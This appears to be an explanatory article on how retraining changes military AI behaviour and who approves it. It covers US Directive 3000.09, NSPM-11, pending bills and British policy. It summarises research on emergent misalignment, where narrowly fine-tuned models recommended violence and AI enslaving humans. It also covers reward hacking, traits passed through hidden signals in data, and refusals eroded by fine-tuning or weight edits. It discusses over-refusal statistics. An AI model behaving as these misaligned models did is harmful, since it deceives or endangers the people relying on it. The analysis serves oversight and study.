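# Joint Civilian and Military Approval of Changes to Military AI Dispositions

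## What a military AI disposition is and how retraining changes it

Under joint approval of changes to military AI, retraining that alters how a fielded system behaves takes effect only after a civilian official, a military lawyer and a commander have each consented. Retraining here means any further training of a model that a force already uses or has approved. The subject has become practical because armed forces now rely on such models. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed to develop prototypes for US military work, including logistics and intelligence, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). In recent operations against Iran, US forces used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer quoted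 in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

To make a conventional weapon behave differently, an engineer has to change its hardware or its fixed code. A trained model can also be changed by further training, which leaves the system's name, screens and casing the same. The retrained system may rank conflicting orders differently, identify different things as targets or decline fewer instructions. Each of these would be a change in a disposition, and who should approve it depends on exactly what has changed.

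### Dispositions as probabilities

A disposition is a system's stable tendency to act in a certain way across a class of situations. One can write it as a probability, such as P(refuse | order of type s), the chance that the system declines an order of type s. "Refuse" here means that the system's reply declines the task, and does not imply that the system has a conscience.

The probability has two origins. A language model usually samples its replies, so the same order can produce a plan on one run and a refusal on the next. A target recogniser typically gives the same answer to the same image every time, and there the uncertainty lies in which images turn up. One formula covers both. Let x be a particular situation in class s, w(x) the share of the class that it makes up, and π(a | x) the probability that the system does a when it meets x. Then

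P(a | s) = Σ w(x) · π(a | x)

where the sum runs over every x in s. Retraining replaces π with a new π′. The intended effect is the shift in P for the class that the trainers had in mind, and a side effect is a shift in some other class. The weights w matter more than they might seem to: a tester who fills the class "unlawful orders" with crude, obvious examples will probably measure a higher refusal rate than the force will see in use.

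In this invented example, a planning system receives 1,000 orders a month, and engineers retrain it to decline fewer of the doubtful ones. An order is manifestly unlawful if a person of ordinary sense would plainly see that it is illegal.

| Type of order (invented figures) | Orders per month | P(refuse) before | P(refuse) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly lawful | 950 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Flagged as possibly unlawful | 45 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
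| Manifestly unlawful | 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Refusals fall from about 51 a month to 23, as the engineers wanted. But the chance that the system complies with an order of the kind in the bottom row also rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, which nobody asked for. Such orders are so rare that this change barely affects the monthly total.

A test can also miss the change. If the retrained version refuses 90% of manifestly unlawful orders, it has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of refusing all 20 in a test. A reviewer needs 29 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A single failure would still be weak evidence of a change, because the old version would produce one in about a quarter of such tests. The reviewer would have to compare both versions on many orders to establish whether the disposition changed.

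A disposition differs from a capability, which is what the system is able to do. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because a model that has lost competence also gives worse answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the side effects of fine-tuning, therefore measures capability and coherence separately from bad behaviour.

Hard-coded limits, such as a line of ordinary code that blocks weapon release inside certain coordinates, lie outside the trained model. Training does not change that code, and an engineer can read it. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates blank replies, which it attributes to filters around the model, from the model's own refusals, because filters are much easier to change or remove.

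Dispositions also differ from operator settings. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. An operator can switch the mode back in the field, but a disposition stays in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, until somebody trains the model again.

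### Three example changes

Change A teaches a target recogniser to identify tanks that the enemy has disguised with tyres. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe the scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, which draws it from a May 2025 symposium of lawyers and technical experts. The tyres kept friendly sensors from recognising the tanks as military objectives, so the force responded with a software update. This led the participants to ask when such an update needs a new legal review. In the notation above, Change A is meant to raise P(classify as target | tank under tyres).

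Change B, in the middle row of the table, makes a planning system refuse fewer of the orders that it flags as possibly unlawful. The change is hypothetical, but the wish for military models that refuse less is real. A contract document that the Pentagon released after a freedom-of-information lawsuit describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security use that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that it had rejected that wording in a draft and that the executed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman also denied that the phrase appears in any active contract with the company. The Intercept reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said the document was not final. The document does not describe the kinds of request that the models should stop refusing, so it is not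 evidence that anyone sought compliance with unlawful orders.

Change C, also hypothetical, alters whose order the planning system follows when two authorities conflict. For example, a field commander might order a strike near a certain dam despite a standing directive from the defence secretary that bars such strikes. Change C takes the system from almost always following the directive to almost always following the commander. Neither version has an engineering fault, and both could score the same on a test of planning skill.

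### How further training moves each disposition

Engineers retrain a model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply inputs with the outputs they want, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning is more likely to produce unexpected behavior, because the model may find a shortcut that scores well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

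For Change A, the engineers would train the recogniser on many labelled pictures of tanks covered in tyres. The recogniser gives each image a score and reports a target when the score passes a threshold. Training that raises the scores of tyre-covered tanks can also raise the scores of similar-looking objects, such as the silage heaps that farmers weigh down with old tyres. Whether such a heap now passes the threshold depends on the pictures of harmless things in the training set.

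Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a related danger, which is that repeated tuning for one narrow setting can overfit the model and make it perform worse in environments that the original training covered but nobody tested in the field. They give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They base this on the well-documented brittleness of such models in general, not on an experiment with a retrained recogniser. This is a reason to test Change A widely, but it does not show how often the harm occurs.

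Change C closely resembles a civilian practice. Developers of language models train them on an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of the sources of instructions. OpenAI's version ranks the system message (from the model's provider) first, followed by instructions from the developer who builds an application, then those from the user, then text returned by a tool such as a search engine. The model should start with the constraints of the highest source and work down the list, adding each source's constraints if they are compatible with those already adopted and ignoring them if they are not.

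In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking. The tasks were deliberately trivial, such as including the word "kiwi" in a reply or keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote lower-ranking messages meant to provoke a violation, and a short program checked whether the reply obeyed the higher-ranking instruction.

The training carried over unevenly to conflicts outside the training tasks. In conflicts between system and user, the share of replies that kept to the higher-ranking instruction rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and between developer and user it rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Between system and developer it stayed at 0.86. The rate of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy, but the model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66. Training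 on a few simple exercises can therefore change which instructions a model follows, but it can fail to improve how the model handles conflicts between the two highest-ranking sources, and it can make the model worse at other things. The result may also not extend to Change C, which would rearrange a ranking, because Guo and colleagues strengthened one that the model already largely followed.

The kinds of conflict a model is trained on matter too. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish the goals of a task from the constraints on it, and report that the existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contain no conflicts between two goals. Fine-tuning two smaller models on such conflicts improved how they handled instructions on tasks they had not seen. Two headquarters that want the same drones in different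 places have conflicting goals, and a model trained only on conflicts over constraints, such as forbidden words and secret PINs, may not handle this as its trainers expect.

### When narrow training changes more than its purpose

Refusal is a trained behaviour, and further training can change it even when nobody intends that. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the best-known evidence that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks in which each answer contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans. On eight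 selected questions, it did so 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

Their control experiments matter for Change B. Training on secure code did not have the effect. Nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching, which led the researchers to suspect that the intent the examples imply matters more than their content. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but did not become broadly harmful. Of the conditions Betley and colleagues tried, this last one is closest to the case that Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) discuss in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They warn that a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to curb excessive refusals could end up with one that deceives its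 users and sabotages systems. The more likely risk in Change B is that compliance spreads from doubtful orders to plainly criminal ones, as described in the bottom row of the table.

Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments are mostly reassuring. They reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then trained separate versions of 12 open models on secure and insecure code to compare them. Only 2 of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in each of two training runs. Three more showed it in one run. They also point out that the original eight questions were picked because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

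Researchers who saved copies of each model during training found that it usually learned the task before it went wrong. In five of the seven runs where the model went wrong, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the task performance; the other two kept 75% and 87%. Betley and colleagues had tested a single 32-billion-parameter model and doubted that stopping early would work. The larger study deserves more weight here, but stopping early depends on somebody checking the saved copies for the right fault.

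An overall safety score may not show which faults to check for after retraining. Domingues and colleagues compared 8 open models before and after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, using 3,202 test items that covered eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall score could differ widely in which behaviours had changed. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of the variation may be due to chance, but the finding is a reason not to use an approval form with only one safety score.

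Reading the training data is not a sure check either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned, even though an approver who read every line of them would have found only numbers.

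All of these experiments evaluated general language models by their written answers. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Still, the experiments show that an accurate description of what retraining is for can leave out part of what it does.

### How often models refuse military requests

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military language models, and they regard most refusals as defects. They had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might wrongly treat as unsafe. Of the 31 public models they tested, DeepSeek R1 refused the fewest questions (25.8%) and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused the most (98.2%).

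In the paper's tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of the questions and a version fine-tuned on military subjects refused 96.7%, so the fine-tuning barely changed the refusal rate. A separate edit of the weights, aimed at refusals, later lowered the rate to 29.0%, but it also reduced performance on other military tasks by an average of 2%.

Refusals have proved less stable in other models. *RefusalGuard (2026)* reports that the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful requests much less often after fine-tuning on harmless material. Its refusal rates fell to between about 0.61 and 0.66 after training on a general set of instructions and answers. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also treats the loss of refusals after harmless specialist training as a known problem. The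 tests differ, since the veterans' questions were legitimate, whereas the Llama model was given harmful requests. Still, it seems unsafe to assume either that ordinary retraining preserves refusals or that it reduces them.

None of these figures measures how a model responds to an unlawful order. *The Law-Following AI Framework (2025)* describes the closest evidence, an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. But the prompts were blatant, and a real unlawful order may look like a routine one with a fact missing.

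A system may also refuse both legitimate and criminal questions at high rates because of a single general tendency to refuse. A planning system that declined everything would score perfectly on the 322 prompts but be useless. An approver of Change B therefore needs the refusal rates for both classes, before and after retraining, and the gap between them. If the system refuses fewer doubtful but lawful orders and still refuses unlawful ones at the same rate, retraining has made it more discriminating. If both rates fall together, it has only become more obedient. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, criticize existing military benchmarks for typically ignoring the law of war, which makes that gap hard to measure at present.

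### The three signatories and what a signature does

In the United States, the civilian officials are the political appointees who run the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. They answer to the President and, through hearings and budgets, to Congress. Military lawyers, or judge advocates, are uniformed officers who advise commanders on the law. The department's general counsel is a civilian who holds a separate office. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to make legal advisers available to commanders. The United States is not a party but has not dissented from that provision, according to the Lieber Institute article.

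Commanders carry out the missions and would have to fight with the retrained system. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators retain appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Change A bears directly on that standard because it alters which objects the recogniser shows a commander.

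Binding orders pass down the chain of command. In the United States, the chain runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders, who each direct the forces assigned to a region or function, and then to their subordinates. A judge advocate advises people in the chain but, as a legal adviser, does not give them orders. Joint approval would go further than this advice by letting someone outside the chain stop a change that someone in it wants.

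The size of the difference depends on how much force the signature has. Suppose the lawyer objects to Change B. If the rule requires only *consultation*, the official in charge must ask the lawyer but may go ahead whatever the answer. *Concurrence* is an office's formal statement that it agrees, but the term doesn't specify what happens without it. One rule may stop the change, while another may send it to a higher official with the objection attached. A *veto* is the power to stop the change by withholding consent. An *override* is a superior's power to proceed despite a veto or a written disagreement.

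Joint approval gives each of the three parties a veto, but the strength of that veto depends on whether anyone can override it. If the Secretary of Defense can override the lawyer, the lawyer's objection to Change B delays the Secretary and leaves a record that others may later read. If nobody can, one legal adviser can hold up a change that the President has ordered. A veto also keeps the old disposition in force, which suits someone worried about Change B, but in the case of Change A it leaves the troops with a recogniser that the enemy already knows how to fool.

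## Who approves such changes now

No published American rule requires a civilian official, a military lawyer and a commander to all consent before a force retrains a model it already uses. The nearest equivalent is the senior review in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. That review requires three signatures, but from a different set of people. The policy dates from 2012, and its latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

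### How the senior review works

The review covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated them. A weapon still counts as autonomous if the operator can stop it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the software may find, track and rank candidates, but an operator selects the individual targets or a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks would be a specific group, but a type of tank is too general, so a drone that hunts for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

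If the Army wants such a drone, it sends a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Three officials must approve the drone before formal development, which in a major programme begins at a decision point called Milestone B. Three officials must approve it again before the Army fields it, which means putting it into operational use and not just tests or exercises. A prototype that troops use in a real operation counts as fielded.

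| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that equipment, doctrine and training let them do so and let them use the weapon lawfully |
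| Failures | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | Deployment and use will follow them |
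| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

At the first stage, the signatories also verify that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must be designed to finish an engagement within the time and area its users intend, or to break off or wait for more input from the operator if it can't. At the second stage, they verify that operators have adequate training and can understand the controls. The directive does not define "appropriate" judgement, so the signatories have a lot of discretion over the first requirement on both lists.

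The requirement for quick reprogramming, which bears directly on retraining, is meant to let engineers correct unintended behaviour that appears in use. A recogniser that mistakes silage heaps for tanks, for example, needs prompt correction. But the same capability lets engineers quickly alter the system's other dispositions. Before approving the weapon, the signatories verify that it can be changed quickly, and most changes come after approval.

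All three signatories must approve. In the directive's flow chart, a review that ends without approval leads to an instruction not to develop or field the system, so each signatory has a veto. The directive does not describe how to settle disagreements among them.

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment, such as incoming missiles;
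- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

These weapons still have to pass tests and a legal review, and the programme should document why it is exempt, both before development and before fielding.

In what the directive calls "cases of urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, to waive the review. The directive neither defines urgency nor limits how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the requirement for senior approval but not the separate rules on testing. It does not formally override a refusal, but the directive does not prevent one signatory from requesting a waiver after another has refused to sign.

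### Applying the rule to the three changes

Under the directive, a weapon that has already passed the review must go through it again if its algorithms, intended missions, intended operating environments, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version. The difference must also be large enough "to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". An approval for "armoured vehicles in any terrain" would therefore allow far more retraining without a new review than an approval for a single model of tank in a desert.

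Change A teaches a recogniser to identify tanks covered with tyres. If the recogniser only shows candidates to an operator, who then picks the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and the change needs no senior review, even if the new version mistakes many tyre-covered silage heaps for tanks. The military department would still have to arrange a legal review of the modification and test whether it had degraded critical safety features.

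If the same recogniser is used in a drone that attacks without further input, the clause on modified weapons applies. The intended targets are still tanks. The tyres are an enemy countermeasure, and they may count as a new one, depending on what the first approval covered. If that approval covered camouflage in general, Change A probably stays within it.

The directive does not define the remaining term, "algorithms". Read narrowly, it means the program code and the structure of the model, which retraining usually leaves alone. Read broadly, it also includes the trained weights, because they determine what the system does. The broader reading makes more sense for a trained model, but it means that every retraining changes the algorithm. The outcome then depends on whether the change is "substantial", which the directive gives no way to measure. In the invented figures for Change B, the chance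 that the system complies with a manifestly unlawful order rises tenfold, while the monthly total of refusals barely changes. An official could call the change substantial or trivial depending on which figure was on the form.

The other four items on the list help little with side effects, because three concern what the force intends and one concerns what it expects the enemy to do, and side effects are neither intended nor expected. A September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons has a more useful trigger. It allows a repeat safety review when a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

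Change B, which makes a planning system refuse fewer doubtful orders, may fall outside the directive because the directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's dictionary includes related equipment in its definition of a weapon system, so a lawyer could argue that a planner that passes targets straight to armed drones is part of the weapon. That argument is much harder to make for a planner that drafts options for a human staff. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software linking the steps from finding a target to striking it should itself count as a weapon system. It adds that this would require a new definition, which suggests that the current one does not clearly cover such software.

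Even if the review covered the planner, it might miss the problem with Change B. None of the listed checks concerns whether a system declines unlawful orders. The check on lawful use concerns whether people can use the weapon lawfully. Elsewhere the directive repeatedly measures good behaviour by whether the weapon acts consistently with the intentions of commanders and operators. A planner that refuses less does more of what its operators intend, so Change B could pass as an improvement by that standard.

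The same standard fails differently for Change C, which retrains the planner to follow the field commander instead of the defence secretary's directive. The two authorities have different intentions, and the standard's text does not rank them. A reviewer who took "commander" to mean the officer using the system would find that the retrained planner conforms better than the old one.

When a military department or agency asks, the directive's working group, made up of officials from the offices involved, advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval. So the organisation that wants a change will often be the first to judge whether it is substantial, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't. However, the directive also provides for the department's testing offices to monitor design changes that need further tests.

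Some newer rules do cover software that is not a weapon. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. These rules are about code written with AI tools. Engineers could carry out Change B by training the planner on new examples without altering its code, and the approval requirement probably would not apply then.

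### Who is missing from the signatures

The three under secretaries are civilians whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The Vice Chairman is the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces but holds an advisory post outside the chain of command. So two civilians and one military officer always sign the review, and none of them is an operational commander.

The directive treats combatant commanders mainly as users of weapons. They must use each weapon in line with its approval and make sure that nobody modifies an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption without a senior review. They can also pass their needs up through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. But the directive does not require their approval for a retrained drone, even if they think it is worse than the old one.

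No military lawyer signs either. The Chairman's legal counsel, a uniformed lawyer, and the department's civilian general counsel are both represented on the working group. The general counsel's office also coordinates on the weapons legal review that the signatories must see completed. A finding that a weapon is unlawful would presumably stop it, but joint approval would also let a lawyer stop a lawful weapon because of how retraining had changed it.

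### How often the review has been used

In 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required a senior review under it. The outlet saw two possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy and lethality to trigger the review, or the Deputy Secretary had waived it for any that did. The Pentagon's statement does not show which is correct.

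Little public evidence has emerged since then. After the 2023 update, a spokesperson said that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The 2019 statement is too old to show that the review is still unused, especially as the Pentagon has since bought many more autonomous drones. But no public case shows how the signatories have applied the words "substantially differ" to a retrained model.

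Congress should know more than the public does, because the defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the department to send it a yearly list of lethal autonomous weapons. The list must include the weapons that the department has approved, exempted by waiver or refused, and those still under review, with dates, according to the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The department may put details in a classified annex. The reports run through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

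According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a later act requires that Congress be notified within 30 days of each waiver and told the reason for it, the weapon involved and how long the waiver should last. Members of Congress can therefore object to a waiver, but usually only after it has taken effect. Retraining that the department judges too minor for a new review would not produce a waiver, so it would not trigger this notice.

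How well the department monitors fielded systems also matters, because monitoring should reveal when a changed weapon needs another review. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the 10 did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment. Ten officials are too few to generalise from, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09. The office responsible for teaching staff about the memo's guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, so it is unlikely that every project gets much expert help.

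### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires yearly reviews of the directive after that. The update must promote "AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

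The memorandum comes closer than the directive to treating dispositions as something to govern. It requires AI systems to be steerable, which it defines as having internal behavior that can be shaped so that the system pursues particular objectives. This is almost a description of retraining. But the memorandum treats steerability as desirable in itself and does not specify which official chooses the objectives. Change B and Change C would both make use of steerability.

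It does require agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The background is a dispute with Anthropic, an AI developer. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March, after Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

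The rule therefore protects the government from its suppliers. If a company retrained the planning system to refuse more orders, it would need federal approval, though nothing in the memorandum prevents a single contracting official from giving it. If the department itself ordered the company to carry out Change B, the government would by definition know of the change and approve it, so the order would satisfy the rule even if no lawyer or commander had seen the change.

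NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as the properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A planning system that follows a field commander against the defence secretary's standing directive does not respect that succession, so the update ought to rule out Change C, or at least send it to the secretary. But a system that executed any order from the top would respect the succession, provided that the objective was lawful, and the definition leaves open who decides whether it is.

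No updated directive had appeared publicly by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department seems more likely to have missed the deadline than to have issued a text without publishing it, because it cleared the 2023 version for public release. By law the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so the committees would learn of an unpublished version. A new text could change the signatories or the clause on modified weapons, but until one appears the 2023 rules are the best guide to who approves what.

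The arguments over the update have mostly concerned speed and definitions. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rushed revision could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or harm to civilians. He also worried that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident to make an ally stop US forces from using its bases. None of his six questions about safeguards concerned who must sign. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. For retraining, the definitions probably matter more than the number of signatures, since another signatory would not affect Change B if the rule still did not cover the planning system.

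NSPM-11 could close that gap another way. It also ordered a policy within 90 days on the use of AI in national security systems generally, a category that includes many military computer systems that are not weapons. If that policy required approval for retraining, it could cover the planner without any change to the directive.

### The attempt to write the review into law

Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the present leadership can replace the 2023 version, which a deputy secretary approved. A statute would bind every later secretary until Congress amended it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists writing the directive's requirements into law as one option for Congress. It also notes that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability.

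The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, the Arms Control Association reported, while working on the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a bill by two Democratic senators, has a similar aim. It would amend title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces, to set requirements for how the defence department reviews and verifies autonomous weapons and AI capabilities. Reed is the senior Democrat on the committee, but he and Coons introduced the bill separately, so the committee may not have adopted its wording.

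The mention of AI capabilities alongside weapons may be the most important part for Changes B and C, because a planning system is an AI capability even if it is not a weapon. Copying the directive into law would achieve less. It would stop a future secretary from removing the three existing signatures, but it would also leave the term "algorithms" undefined, and adding a commander or a lawyer as a signatory would then take an act of Congress.

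The authorisation act was still unfinished in early December. The committee had approved its version, S.4784, by 18 votes to 9, but an attempt to bring it to the Senate floor failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, because ending debate normally takes 60 votes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own version, H.R.8800, by 216 to 212 on 22 July. As of mid-November, staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. One of their disagreements was over a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* indicates that the Pentagon's parallel plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command still lacked firm support in December.

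Both bills expire if Congress does not enact a final version before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. Failing to enact a final version in December would therefore delay codification but might well make it more likely.

### How rules of engagement compare

Armed forces can change how their human members use force, without changing their weapons, by changing the rules of engagement. These rules direct when, where and how members may use force, so a new rule can make the same soldiers act differently in the same situation. Commanders, lawyers and civilians all shape such changes, which are the closest existing parallel to changes in a military AI's dispositions.

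In the United States, the baseline is the *Standing Rules of Engagement*, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs issued in 2005 with the Secretary of Defense's approval. They cover self-defence and provide for supplemental measures, which adapt the rules to a particular mission. A commander who wants wider authority typically has operations officers draft a request, with a judge advocate advising on the law and on what higher orders allow. The request then goes up the chain of command. The President or the Secretary must approve some measures, a combatant commander must approve others, and subordinate commanders can authorise the rest. Subordinates can tighten the rules they receive but cannot loosen them, and they must report any restriction they place on rules the Secretary approved.

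All three parties take part, but at every level one person decides and the lawyer only advises. Commanders who ignore legal advice take a serious personal risk, so they often follow it. Rules of engagement are a good precedent for involving lawyers and commanders early, but they give little support for letting either block a decision that the Secretary has made.

They also show why Change C is odd. If the field commander ordered a human planner to strike near the dam, the planner should refer the conflict upwards, because the commander has no authority to lift the Secretary's restriction. After Change C, the planning system would follow the commander almost every time, although nobody had applied to relax the restriction. The engineers would in effect have rewritten a rule of engagement, and they could have done it as a software update.

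Change A has a more modest counterpart in training soldiers to recognise a new disguise. Their own commanders can arrange that, and nobody would expect the Secretary to approve it. If approval of retraining worked like approval of rules of engagement, the level of approval would depend on whose authority the change affected, and many updates to recognisers would still be approved at a low level.

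The comparison is weaker in what the approver can inspect. An officer can read a proposed rule, object to a phrase and later withdraw the rule with a message, but a retrained model contains no such phrase to strike out. The description of an update may also cover only part of what it changes, as the experiments on narrow training showed.

### The British rule

The UK Ministry of Defence bases its policy on the use of AI rather than on a weapon's autonomy. Its Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), applies to AI across defence, from office software to weapons, so it covers planning systems whether or not they count as weapons.

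JSP 936 requires the main organisations within the ministry and the armed forces to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees their AI work's compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. Project teams must assess a system's ethical and safety risks and manage them throughout its life, including after it enters service. Separate rules govern the legal review of new weapons.

In Britain, Changes B and C would at least fall within the responsibilities of an identifiable official, whereas under the American directive they might not reach any of the signatories. For a drone that selects its own targets, the American rule is stricter about who must consent, because it names three offices and requires all of them to approve. JSP 936 does not give a civilian, a lawyer and a commander each a veto over retraining. It is also ministry policy, so the ministry can revise it without new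 legislation, a weakness it shares with the directive.

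## What civilian officials and commanders can each judge

A veto over retraining is useful only if its holder can tell a bad change from a good one. Scholars have argued since the 1950s over which military questions civilians are competent to decide. The two best-known answers imply quite different roles for civilian officials and commanders in approving a retrained model.

### Huntington and Cohen on ends and means

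In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that officers form a profession, much as doctors do. Their expertise is the management of violence, which takes most of a career to learn. Statesmen decide what a war is for and what the country will spend on it. Officers tell them what is feasible and then choose how to fight. Huntington wanted civilians to leave officers a sphere of their own because he thought professionally independent officers would stay out of politics.

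The historian Eliot Cohen disagreed in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion as wartime leaders. All four questioned their generals about details that Huntington would have left to them, and sometimes overruled them. Cohen argues that means are political too, because a choice of target or weapon can decide whether a war achieves its purpose. He recommends an "unequal dialogue", in which civilians and officers argue bluntly and repeatedly but the civilian has the final word.

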